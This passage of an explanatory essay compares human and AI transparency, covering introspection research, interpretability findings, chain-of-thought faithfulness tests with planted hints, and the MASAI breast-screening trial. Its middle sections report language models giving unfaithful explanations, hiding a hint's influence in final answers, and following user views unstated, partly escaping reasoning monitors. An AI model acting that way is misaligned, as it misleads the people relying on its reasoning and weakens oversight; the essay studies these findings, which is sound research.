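Random guessing would have identified the right method about 17 per cent of the time. People therefore did better than chance at identifying their method, but were usually wrong. They were much better at knowing which features had mattered. About half the participants in the home experiments had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Without them, the average correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

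People might have done this without introspection, by recalling their choices and drawing the same conclusions as anyone else would. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other participants one person's choices and paid them according to how accurately they inferred that person's weights and method. These observers did worse, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. The people who made the choices seem to have known something that an observer could not infer, although the researchers accept that it might have been a memory of similar past choices.

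Specialists did not expect these results. The researchers described the home experiments to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted higher.

The set-up favoured self-knowledge in several ways. The table listed every feature, and participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. Nobody had a prejudice to hide, whereas Morris and colleagues note that people may prefer not to know about social biases that affect their choices. Participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and those who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others. A patient could not find out whether her doctor explains his decisions accurately by asking him whether he is good at introspection.

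A student thesis on food choice had a much less encouraging result. Farber (2026) gave 471 people 27 choices between foods that varied on nine features, and only 12.9 per cent gave top rankings that matched what their choices implied. But 27 choices are few for estimating the weights of nine features. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed they needed about that many.

These findings can be reconciled with choice blindness. People judging a face or an interview aren't given a list of features, so they have to find words for an impression. A loan officer who compares income, debts and repayment history on a form has a task closer to choosing a home from a table, and she may well know which figure decided her choice. A bank could check this by comparing the weights she reports with her past decisions, as the researchers did with their participants. The claim that human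 experts are as opaque as AI is therefore least plausible for decisions based on listed facts, though these are also the decisions for which a simple, readable algorithm is easiest to build.

### Reasons as commitments

Peters thinks the double standard argument would miss something important even if people often invented their reasons. He draws on mindshaping, a philosophical theory which holds that when people say what they believe or why they acted, they not only describe their minds but also commit themselves to thinking and acting accordingly, and other people hold them to that commitment.

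His example is a recruiter who rejects an applicant and says that the CV shows too little relevant experience. If she then makes decisions that conflict with this reason, people who find out will criticise her rather than conclude that experience only sometimes matters to her. Most people want to avoid such criticism, so they try to act on the reasons they have given. An explanation that was false when the recruiter gave it can then become true of her later decisions.

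Explanation software does not have this effect on the system it explains. Peters imagines a system that predicts which convicts will reoffend, trained on records in which age, ethnicity and criminal history are correlated. A separate program attributes one person's high-risk rating to his age, when the system really relied on his ethnicity. The mistake is easy to miss because the correlation makes the explanation a fairly good predictor of the system's outputs. It will remain until a programmer finds and corrects it. A human official who gave age as her reason would tend to give weight to age in later cases.

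Developers could try to force the system to follow its explanations. Peters replies that this would defeat the purpose of using it, because if a simple explanation could determine every output, nobody would need the complicated system. His reply assumes that more accurate systems have to be more opaque, which he grants for the sake of argument. His argument concerns a separate program that interprets a finished model, so it may not apply to language models that state their own reasons.

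He again cites choice blindness experiments as evidence. In follow-up studies, people who had explained a choice they never made saw the same two faces again and tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. Strandberg and others found something similar with political attitudes. They asked people to rate policy statements, then misled some of them into thinking they had endorsed the opposite view. Many did not notice and gave reasons for that view. The resulting change in attitude was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

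These results show that people stick to a position they have defended, but they provide less support for the claim that people stick to the reason they gave for it. Suppose a participant says she chose a photograph because the woman in it has dark hair. Peters's theory predicts that dark hair will count for more when she judges other faces. Choosing the same photograph again doesn't test that, because she might just remember it as the one she liked.

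Peters also argues that if stated reasons were usually false, people would constantly accuse one another of inconsistency, and that such accusations are rare. Their rarity is weak evidence that officials state their real reasons when nobody compares their decisions. A rejected applicant, for example, sees only his own letter and can't know whether the recruiter hired somebody with less experience the following week.

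However, the argument raises a problem for the humanlike explanations that Zerilli and colleagues want from AI. When a doctor says she prescribed a flu drug because the patient was sneezing and had a headache, the patient can reasonably expect her to prescribe it to the next patient with those symptoms. Peters worries that people will expect the same consistency when a program lists those symptoms, although the program can't make the system's decisions consistent with that list. He wants people who receive these explanations to know this, but recognises that knowing it may make them distrust accurate systems.

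### Where expert intuition comes from

Peters's second reply applies even when an expert cannot explain her decision at all. Experts once did slowly and deliberately much of what they now do quickly and unconsciously. A medical student learns which signs matter and why, applies the rules step by step while her teachers correct her, and after years of practice sees the answer immediately. By then she may have forgotten the reasons. Her intuition is opaque, but it developed from reasons that other people had examined and accepted. An AI system, by contrast, finds correlations in its training data largely by itself.

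This is plausible for a skill such as arithmetic, where most people can remember learning the rules, but less so for other skills. Hinton's example of recognising a handwritten 2 suggests that some perceptual knowledge never existed as rules, and radiologists may learn part of their skill from thousands of scans, much as a neural network does. Peters concedes that people also absorb stereotypes and unjust practices during their training. A respectable origin makes an intuition more credible in general, but a patient still can't tell whether her diagnosis came from good teaching or from a prejudice her doctor picked up.

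### What a commitment is worth to the person affected

Peters's main argument is similarly limited because it concerns what the decision-maker will do next. He acknowledges that a commitment cannot change the cause of a past decision. Suppose the recruiter rejected an applicant because she disliked his accent, but told him he lacked experience. If she applies the experience rule consistently from then on, later applicants will know what to expect. But the first applicant will still have received a false explanation, and he may spend a year gaining experience that would not have helped him.

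Consistency might not help the later applicants either. If the job requires no experience, the recruiter's improvised excuse has become a bad rule, and she will now turn away good candidates she would otherwise have hired. Or she may follow the rule and go on disliking accents, since Peters claims only that the stated reason becomes part of what determines her decisions. But she can't openly give an accent as her reason, and having to give an acceptable reason may gradually make the accent matter less. Which of these happens probably depends on whether anyone keeps a record of her reasons and asks her to justify them.

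Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of AI, particularly in fields such as medicine and law where colleagues check one another. He accepts that AI could still be more transparent overall, and to his knowledge nobody had directly compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions. But if he is right about some cases, Hill's first premise is false as a claim about all of them. A defender of the double standard argument could claim instead that AI is usually at least as transparent as humans, but would then have to show that a given system is at least as transparent as the particular expert it is meant to replace.

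## Language models that state their reasons

Some neural networks may be what Günther and Kasirzadeh call proper black boxes, with no reasons that anyone could put into words. If so, Zerilli and colleagues cannot count on always finding an explanation in terms of beliefs and reasons. Since Günther and Kasirzadeh wrote, however, researchers have found recognisable concepts inside some networks, and language models (networks trained to produce text) now routinely state reasons for their answers.

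### A dog in 1,200 pixels

Günther and Kasirzadeh's example is a network that decides whether a photograph contains a dog. It has 1,200 inputs, each giving the colour of one pixel, and it combines them into more complex features. Some of these may correspond to an edge or a pattern of colours. Others may be combinations like this one, where x₁ is the value of the first pixel, x₂ the value of the second, and so on:

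x₁⁷ × 1/x₂³ × x₄ × ∛x₅

Suppose a network's answer depends largely on a feature that has no name, unlike a snout or a tail. It might be true that the network would have reported a dog if the second pixel had been blue. But the colour of that pixel may make no difference in the next photograph, so supposing that the network "believes" blue pixels there indicate dogs wouldn't help anyone predict its answers. Dennett allows people to take the intentional stance, which means attributing beliefs to a system, only when this helps them predict what it will do. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that the intentional stance doesn't apply to a proper black box, and that people can explain such a system only by its design. They think a double standard is unavoidable for these systems because nobody demands that kind of explanation from human experts.

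Separate software could produce a simpler account of the network, for example that it looks for ears. Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody could check whether this account was faithful, because nobody knows what the original feature means.

The argument is more convincing for photographs than for car insurance, where every input already has a name. It may also apply to people as much as to machines. Someone who recognises a dog can't describe how her brain processes the light reaching her eyes, and Hinton's example of the handwritten 2 suggests that the features she lists may not be the ones she used. Her advantage is that she can point to the tail, and somebody else can check that it is there. It is also unclear whether explaining the design would help, since the formula above does that and would teach a dog owner nothing.

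### Finding concepts inside a network

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to find features that match human concepts. Researchers asked one of the company's Claude language models for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. Inside the model, they found features representing that Dallas is in Texas, then others representing that the capital of Texas is Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

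This replacement is the kind of check that Günther and Kasirzadeh thought was missing. The explanation "the model used the idea of Texas" is in ordinary words, and it correctly predicts what happens when someone removes that idea. So a network with billions of obscure numerical operations isn't necessarily a complete black box.

Even for short, simple prompts, however, the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and the part it missed could contain features like the one in the dog example. Some of what it showed may also have been a product of the tools. People needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a loan application with supporting documents is far longer.

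### Carrying the one

The same research found a clear case of a model wrongly describing how it reached an answer. When Claude added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

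Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding. Its explanation is a good justification, since anyone who follows it can confirm that the answer is 95, but it isn't faithful, because it doesn't describe how the model got the answer. The shoppers who chose the right-hand stockings and praised their quality also gave an unfaithful explanation, and because the stockings were identical, it didn't justify their choice either.

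Some of Claude's explanations were right. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step that its written working described. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which they found no trace. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it. Failing to find the cosine calculation is weaker evidence than finding the features for the square root, because the researchers' method shows only part of the computation and could have missed it.

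### Testing explanations with a hint

Many recent language models are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers commonly test whether it is an accurate record by planting a hint in the prompt.

Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they assume the hint was responsible. They keep only these cases and count how often the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

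In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints that added text changed 10,276 answers. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. As a second measure, a program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor believes", and three language models voted on the texts where it found none.

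| Model | Acknowledged the hint, main measure | Acknowledged the hint, second measure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% |
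| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

If hints changed 100 of DeepSeek-R1's answers, its reasoning would acknowledge the hint in about 75 of them, on the main measure. In the other 25 or so, a reader would find an argument for a wrong answer with no acknowledgment of the hint that prompted it. For Seed-1.6-Flash, there would be about 60 such cases.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. According to Young, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and others, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints almost twice as often in Young's later study, which used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The model itself may also have changed between the studies.

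The two measures also disagree because a model's explanation can mention a hint without saying that it affected the answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, 97.3 per cent of the explanations were faithful by the second measure, but only 53.9 per cent were by the main one. A recruiter might likewise mention an applicant's accent in her notes but say that she rejected him for lack of experience.

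Models acknowledged a hint least often, in 35.5 per cent of cases, when the hint was that they had given a particular answer in a previous conversation. This figure may exaggerate their unfaithfulness. Any change to a question can lead an uncertain model to a different answer, which will sometimes match the hint by chance. The hint about a previous conversation changed only about 11 per cent of answers, so chance matches could make up a larger share of its cases than they do for more persuasive hints.

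A patient who reads only a model's final answer may never find out what influenced it. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young thinks the models suppress what they have recognised, though some final answers may be too short to mention it.

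### Hints in emails and files

Outside these tests, a system that assesses job applications might find a manager's preference in an email rather than in a question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on 15 models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers gave each model evidence that the user was liberal or conservative, either in a plain summary or in raw material such as emails. The model received this evidence in the user's message or through a tool, such as a file lookup.

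They then counted how often models stated in their reasoning that they had decided to tailor the answer to the user's views, which is a stricter test than whether they mentioned those views. If 50 out of 100 answers follow the user's views and the models state that decision in 30 of them, the other 20 follow those views without saying so. The share of such unstated cases was 3 to 21 percentage points higher on every model when the evidence came through a tool. Models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help.

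Gema and colleagues also used another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect when an answer had followed the user's views. On average, it rated an answer that had done so above one that hadn't about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Giving it the chain of thought as well as the answer raised that figure by less than two percentage points, and made no clear difference when the evidence had come through a tool. A weaker monitor benefited slightly more.

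These results concern whether models mention an influence without being asked about it. A person who doesn't mention an influence might still describe it correctly if asked, and a model might too.

### Asking a model for its weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models directly about their reasons. One co-author, Adam Morris, led the research on how well people know why they chose a home or a film, and the method is similar. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to imitate 100 imaginary decision-makers. Each character's preferences were random weights from -100 to +100 on five features, so one character, Macbeth, who was shopping for a flat, might like low ceilings and dislike natural light. The training data included 50 choices by each character but not the weights.

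The researchers then estimated the weights from the models' new choices, and asked the models in separate conversations how much each feature counted. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For versions not trained in these preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and -0.01, so common sense about what people want in a flat doesn't explain the result. The models also couldn't have inferred their preferences by looking back at their choices, which weren't in the same conversation.

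Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the rest. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for preferences that nobody had deliberately given the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

Plunkett and colleagues compare these figures with the 0.80 that Morris found when people chose between homes. The comparison is encouraging, but people did that without special training, and the models' figures make their reports seem more accurate than they are. If the weights are spread evenly between -100 and +100, a report that correctly gave only the direction of each preference would correlate with them at about 0.87. Even after training, the models' reports contained substantial errors. Plunkett and colleagues also don't claim that the models introspected. Learning a preference may, as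 a side effect, have taught them to describe it.

Still, these results suggest that a model's account of itself can be at least partly accurate. Claude's account of addition was wrong, but GPT-4o's account of Macbeth's tastes was partly right. People show a similar mixture, since they can misreport why they liked a face but report fairly well what they wanted in a home.

### When the explanation comes first

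Peters's claim that an AI explanation doesn't affect the system it explains was about separate programs. A reasoning model writes the text before the answer and uses it as input when producing the answer, so the text can help determine the answer.

Researchers have measured how much a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning by tampering with that reasoning. If the model gives the same answer after someone cuts the reasoning short or inserts a mistake, the answer probably didn't depend on that part. Lanham and others did this with Claude models and found that the effect varied substantially from task to task, as Young reports. Another method is to make a model unlearn the knowledge behind one step and see whether its answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that even the studies designed to check these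 measures rely on particular tasks, so their results may not apply to others.

Peters's claim therefore doesn't hold for every system that explains itself. But a reason can shape one answer without committing the system to follow it in later ones. A recruiter who has given a reason for rejecting one applicant can hold herself to it when she assesses another next week. A model usually assesses the next applicant in a new conversation, where the text it wrote about the first can't influence the decision unless someone saves it and supplies it again.

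No published experiment seems to test whether models keep to their stated reasons across conversations. Plunkett and colleagues come closest. Their models made choices in some conversations and, in others, reported how much weight they gave each factor. The reports partly matched the choices, so a report can help people who rely on a model predict its choices in other conversations. The match doesn't show that giving the report made the model choose that way. To test that, researchers would have to compare a model's later choices with and without an earlier request for its reasons.

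Young's hint about a previous conversation gives some idea of how a model might respond to a reminder of its past. Claiming that a model had already chosen an answer changed about 11 per cent of its answers, while citing a professor changed 34 per cent. The supposed earlier choice seems to have influenced these models less than an expert's opinion. But the claim was false, the suggested answer was wrong, and the hint concerned an answer rather than a reason, so models might respond differently to a genuine record.

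### Running the decision again

Both people and language models give convincing explanations that leave out what influenced their decisions. This is much easier to detect in a model, because one can repeat its decision with a single factor changed.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-3-27B, a model from Google, explained a short program that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 attempts, the model said that one instruction would produce numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The program called its two settings "max" and "min", although "max" wasn't a maximum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had misled it.

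An employer who uses a model can submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's nationality, and see whether the verdict changes. A human recruiter who disliked an applicant's accent can't interview him again without remembering the first interview, and a programmer asked the same question 60 times would remember it from earlier attempts.

An investigation like the one into Gemma's mistake costs about one or two dollars. But Karvonen and colleagues think many of the explanations they obtained this way are partly wrong or leave out important causes, since the experiments show only the effects of changes that someone thought to try. The experiments also require access to the system. A rejected applicant usually can't rerun an employer's model, so he depends on the employer or an auditor to do it.

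Researchers can also measure a model's internal activity, as they did with Claude and Texas, but this doesn't yet make its behaviour easy to predict. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI system a model's response and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter it. The system did no better with any of three tools that describe the model's internal activity in words or as lists of features. The relevant cause appeared explicitly in one tool's output in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the change mattered. The researchers let the tools only observe the model, because altering its internal state could come close to running the experiment itself. The Texas result was convincing because researchers did intervene in the model's internal activity, which nobody can do as precisely in a dermatologist's brain.

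### What greater transparency would justify

Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that algorithms can be more transparent than humans, a claim Zerilli and colleagues had never seen anyone make. They point out that the design of most algorithms is easier to study and change than the brain. Everyone in the dispute agrees that important decisions should be as transparent as they reasonably can be. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that if machines can be more transparent, we should by default demand more transparency from them. They also suggest, without developing the point, that people have a right to privacy that machines lack. There might be good reasons not to scan a judge's brain, for example, even if the scan could reveal why she refused bail.

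Their comparison between algorithms and brains is less persuasive for today's largest language models, which have over a trillion parameters. Knowing how those parameters are arranged doesn't tell us why the model rejected an applicant. The experiments support their claim better, because they can test a model's explanation in ways that are impossible or unacceptable with a person.

This evidence supports the first premise of Hill's double standard argument, that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. It does so at least for people who have access to the system and time to test it. But it weakens the second premise, that if AI is equally transparent, demanding more transparency from it is a mistake. A hospital can test its software by repeating a diagnosis 30 times with one symptom changed, for a few dollars. We don't ask this of a doctor because she can't do it, but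 that doesn't excuse the hospital from testing its software.

How transparent models can be also depends on how companies build them. In September 2026, OpenAI found that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models (quoted in Gizmodo). Some AI safety experts fear that design choices across the industry will eventually make models' reasoning completely opaque to people (Fortune, 2026). A regulator who asked only that models be as transparent as doctors would give companies little reason to prevent this.

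## Breast screening with AI and the claim that accuracy is enough

A hospital might decide that it doesn't need to know how its software works as long as the software works well. Breast screening is a good test of that position because screening programmes already judge radiologists largely by their results, and a Swedish trial has compared screening with and without AI in more than 100,000 women.

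### Why women trust radiologists they never meet

A woman who has a mammogram rarely meets the radiologists who read it. She relies on their credentials as specialist doctors and on the screening programme's checks on their work. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every scan. Lång (2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Radiologists can discuss difficult cases at a consensus meeting.

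Programmes also track their results. The recall rate is the share of women called back for more tests, and the detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds in women whose scans had seemed clear. Programmes can calculate all of these figures without asking a radiologist to explain herself, though she may have to defend her opinion to a colleague at a consensus meeting.

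The figures are less informative about individual radiologists than one might expect. The Swedish programme finds about five cancers per 1,000 women, according to Healthcare in Europe, so a radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year will find about 25. By chance alone she might find 20 one year and 30 the next, so it could take many years to tell a good reader from a mediocre one. Programmes with two readers also miss many cancers. The German one detected only about 70 to 72 per cent of them between 2011 and 2016, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes.

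### What the Swedish trial tested

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe MASAI, which they believe was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to either screening with AI or the usual reading by two radiologists.

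In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to read the scan before switching on the marks. They were also told to recall any woman whose scan was among the riskiest 1 per cent, unless the program had obviously raised a false alarm.

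The researchers then had to wait two years to count the interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reports the rates, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of women.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
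| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, the radiologists found 76 more cancers and did 44 per cent fewer readings, while only seven more healthy women had to come back for tests. These results are impressive, but those for interval cancers are less clear, although Lund University announced them with the words "Fewer missed cancer cases". The difference of 11 could easily be chance, and the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the AI procedure no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent, which they narrowly did.

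Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by a total that includes interval cancers, which appear between screenings. For example, 338 out of 420 gives 80.5 per cent. Most of the rise comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. There were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the extra ones would probably have gone unnoticed for at least two years, and some might never have harmed anyone, but they all raise the sensitivity figure. Hernström and colleagues have some evidence that most were worth finding, since they were mainly small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the number of low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts didn't rise.

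MASAI tested radiologists working with AI, not AI alone. At least one radiologist read every scan, and radiologists made every decision to recall a woman. Hinton's patient, by contrast, had to choose between a human surgeon and an AI one. The closest evidence on AI alone comes from another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI found about 98 cancers for every 100 that two radiologists found, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. But radiologists also read those scans, and scans that the AI flagged went to a consensus conference before anyone recalled the woman.

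### Checking the answer without an explanation

Transpara gives a score and marks an area without giving a reason for either. The radiologists seem to have managed without one, perhaps because they could look at the marked area and judge for themselves whether it contained a tumour. A biopsy can then show whether they were right.

Robbins (2025) argues in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* that explanations have no ethical value when people can verify an AI system's answer. If the AI calls a mole cancerous and a biopsy shows that it is benign, we know the AI was wrong, whatever its reasons were. An explanation might still help researchers discover a new sign of skin cancer.

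This works better for alarms than for reassurance, because a woman whose scan looks clear doesn't have a biopsy. If the AI gives her a low score and the one radiologist who reads her scan also misses the tumour, the mistake may come to light only when she finds a lump a year later. The trial shows that such mistakes are at most slightly more common overall than with two radiologists, but she can't check whether her own scan was misread.

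### The comparison with drugs

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises an argument that the philosopher Alex John London bases on such cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, so it is unreasonable to hold AI to a higher standard. If a hospital rejects an accurate system for a less accurate one that people can interpret, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests. London limits the argument to areas where "our knowledge of underlying causal systems is lacking", which covers a good deal of medicine.

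His argument has an advantage over the one about human opacity, because it doesn't depend on how accurately people report their reasons. A psychiatrist may accurately report that she prescribes lithium because trials showed it works, and still not know why it works.

MASAI provides the kind of evidence that London argues for, but a drug is easier to test once and for all because it doesn't change. Aspirin is the same molecule it was in 1950, while MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara and there is already a version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the two on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found by screening, against 87.1 per cent for the older one, but it was no better at picking out scans from women who later had interval cancers. The new version is probably an improvement,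 but because the score determines which scans get a second reader, a hospital that installs the new version is no longer following exactly the procedure that the trial tested.

Every mammogram in MASAI also came from one manufacturer's machines, and the developers had adjusted the program so that it would give each score to about a tenth of the scans. On a different machine, the program might give far more scans a 10, which would overload the radiologists, or far fewer, which would leave high-risk scans with only one reader. Women elsewhere may also differ from those in Malmö in their range of ages and breast densities.

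The contrast with drugs is not absolute, since bacteria become resistant to antibiotics and a drug that works in the young may harm the old. Some evidence also suggests that the benefits of AI screening carry over to other places. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, and that in a German study of 463,094 women the rates were 5.7 without AI and 6.7 with it. These women were not assigned at random, so other differences between the groups could have contributed, but the gains are similar to those in Sweden.

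Software is also easier to retest than a drug, because a hospital can run a new version on thousands of old scans before using it on patients. Software changes are therefore a good reason to keep measuring performance, but a weaker reason to demand explanations, since an explanation of how version 1.7 read a scan wouldn't show that version 2.1 reads it well.

Medicine already demands a stronger track record from AI than from radiologists, and few people seem to mind. No individual radiologist has been tested in a randomised trial of 100,000 women, and such a trial would be impossible. A radiologist also reads only a few thousand scans a year, whereas one program may read them for a whole country. It isn't unfair to ask the program for evidence that no radiologist could provide, even if the two are equally opaque.

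### Low risk because of intensive care

An accuracy figure can also mislead when the software has not changed. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, retells the best-known example, from the 1990s. Researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could treat the low-risk ones at home. The most accurate was a neural network. But another model, trained on the same data, consisted of rules that people could read, and one rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

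Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors knew this and usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they were treated so well that fewer of them died than other patients. The pattern in the records was real, so a model that predicted an asthma patient would survive was usually right, and its prediction would have counted as a success in any test on records from the same hospitals. It would have become dangerous only when a doctor relied on it to send such a patient home. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

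London could reply that the researchers measured how well the model predicted deaths under existing care, when they should have measured what would happen if doctors followed it. A randomised trial would have tested that, as MASAI did for screening. This is a good reply, but a trial of the pneumonia model might have revealed the error through the deaths of asthma patients, whereas reading the model's rule revealed it without harming anyone.

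The example supports letting people read the whole model before it is used. Somebody who knew about asthma did so before any patient depended on it, and an explanation to each patient afterwards would have come too late. Post hoc tools may also be worse at revealing such errors. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites research suggesting that these tools may not detect a model's reliance on a misleading correlation that nobody suspected.

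### How a better tool can give worse results

Buijsman argues that even someone who cares only about outcomes should often want explanations. An AI system usually advises a person who makes the decision, and that person may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. So we can't tell how accurate the final decisions will be from the system's accuracy alone.

In one experiment he cites, people had to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI that was right 86 per cent of the time. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of cases. They were right 53.9 per cent of the time with the advice and 55.5 per cent without it. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with an AI that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those with one that was 75 per cent accurate, and they spent less time and clicked on less. They seem to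 have stopped concentrating because the tool was so good.

A worse result is possible even when everyone is paying attention. In this invented example, doctors at two hospitals must decide whether each of 1,000 patients has pneumonia. The first hospital has an opaque tool that is right about 920 of them. It outputs only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", so the doctors can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, and they overrule a tenth of each. The second hospital has a tool that is right about only 880 patients, but it shows what each answer is based on. Its doctors notice when it has classified an old scar as an infection, and they correct 72 of its 120 mistakes while wrongly overruling 12 good answers.

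| | Opaque tool | Tool with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from the tool | 920 | 880 |
| Correct answers the doctors overruled | 92 | 12 |
| Mistakes the doctors corrected | 8 | 72 |
| Correct final decisions | 836 | 940 |

The hospital with the less accurate tool makes 104 more correct decisions. It would still do better even if the first hospital ordered its doctors to follow the opaque tool every time, because they would then make only 920 correct decisions.

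But the result depends on how many mistakes the explanations help doctors catch. If the doctors still overruled 12 correct answers, they would have to correct 52 of the 120 mistakes to match the opaque tool with doctors who always follow it. With only 20 corrections, they would get 888 patients right, and the second hospital should have bought the opaque tool and told its doctors to follow it. Buijsman's argument needs evidence that explanations help people catch mistakes. The evidence about recruiters doesn't show this, because it compares more and less accurate tools, not tools with and without explanations.

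Buijsman also argues that if a doctor simply followed the AI and nobody knows why it was wrong, it is hard to account for the error or prevent the next one. Some errors are easy to work out from their pattern, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light. Most are subtler, and he thinks explanations would allow more precise repairs. He admits that this may be partly wishful thinking, since developers can often repair a network only by retraining it on different data.

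Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, there is no outcome-based argument for replacing it with a less accurate one that people can explain. MASAI seems to be such a case. It measured the decisions radiologists made with the software, not just its accuracy, and those decisions were at least as good as before.

His advice is to use AI for tasks where a person can explain the final decision without mentioning the AI. One system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests which tests to run next without estimating whether the patient has it, so the doctor can explain her diagnosis by citing the test results. He also approves of screening in which a radiologist and an AI read each scan independently. MASAI went against this advice, because the radiologists saw the AI's score and had instructions to recall almost everyone whose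 score was in the top 1 per cent. It still worked, though a more independent reading might have worked even better.

### Arguing with the machine

A doctor may want reasons from an AI, as she does from a colleague, to find out whether she should change her mind. *Critical Engagement* (Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu 2025, in *Philosophy & Technology*) treats this as the main value of transparency in medicine. It imagines a doctor who has decided on one treatment when an AI recommends another. She sees that the AI took account of the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and finds that people of that ethnicity are more prone to a certain genetic disease. She had overlooked this, so she changes the treatment.

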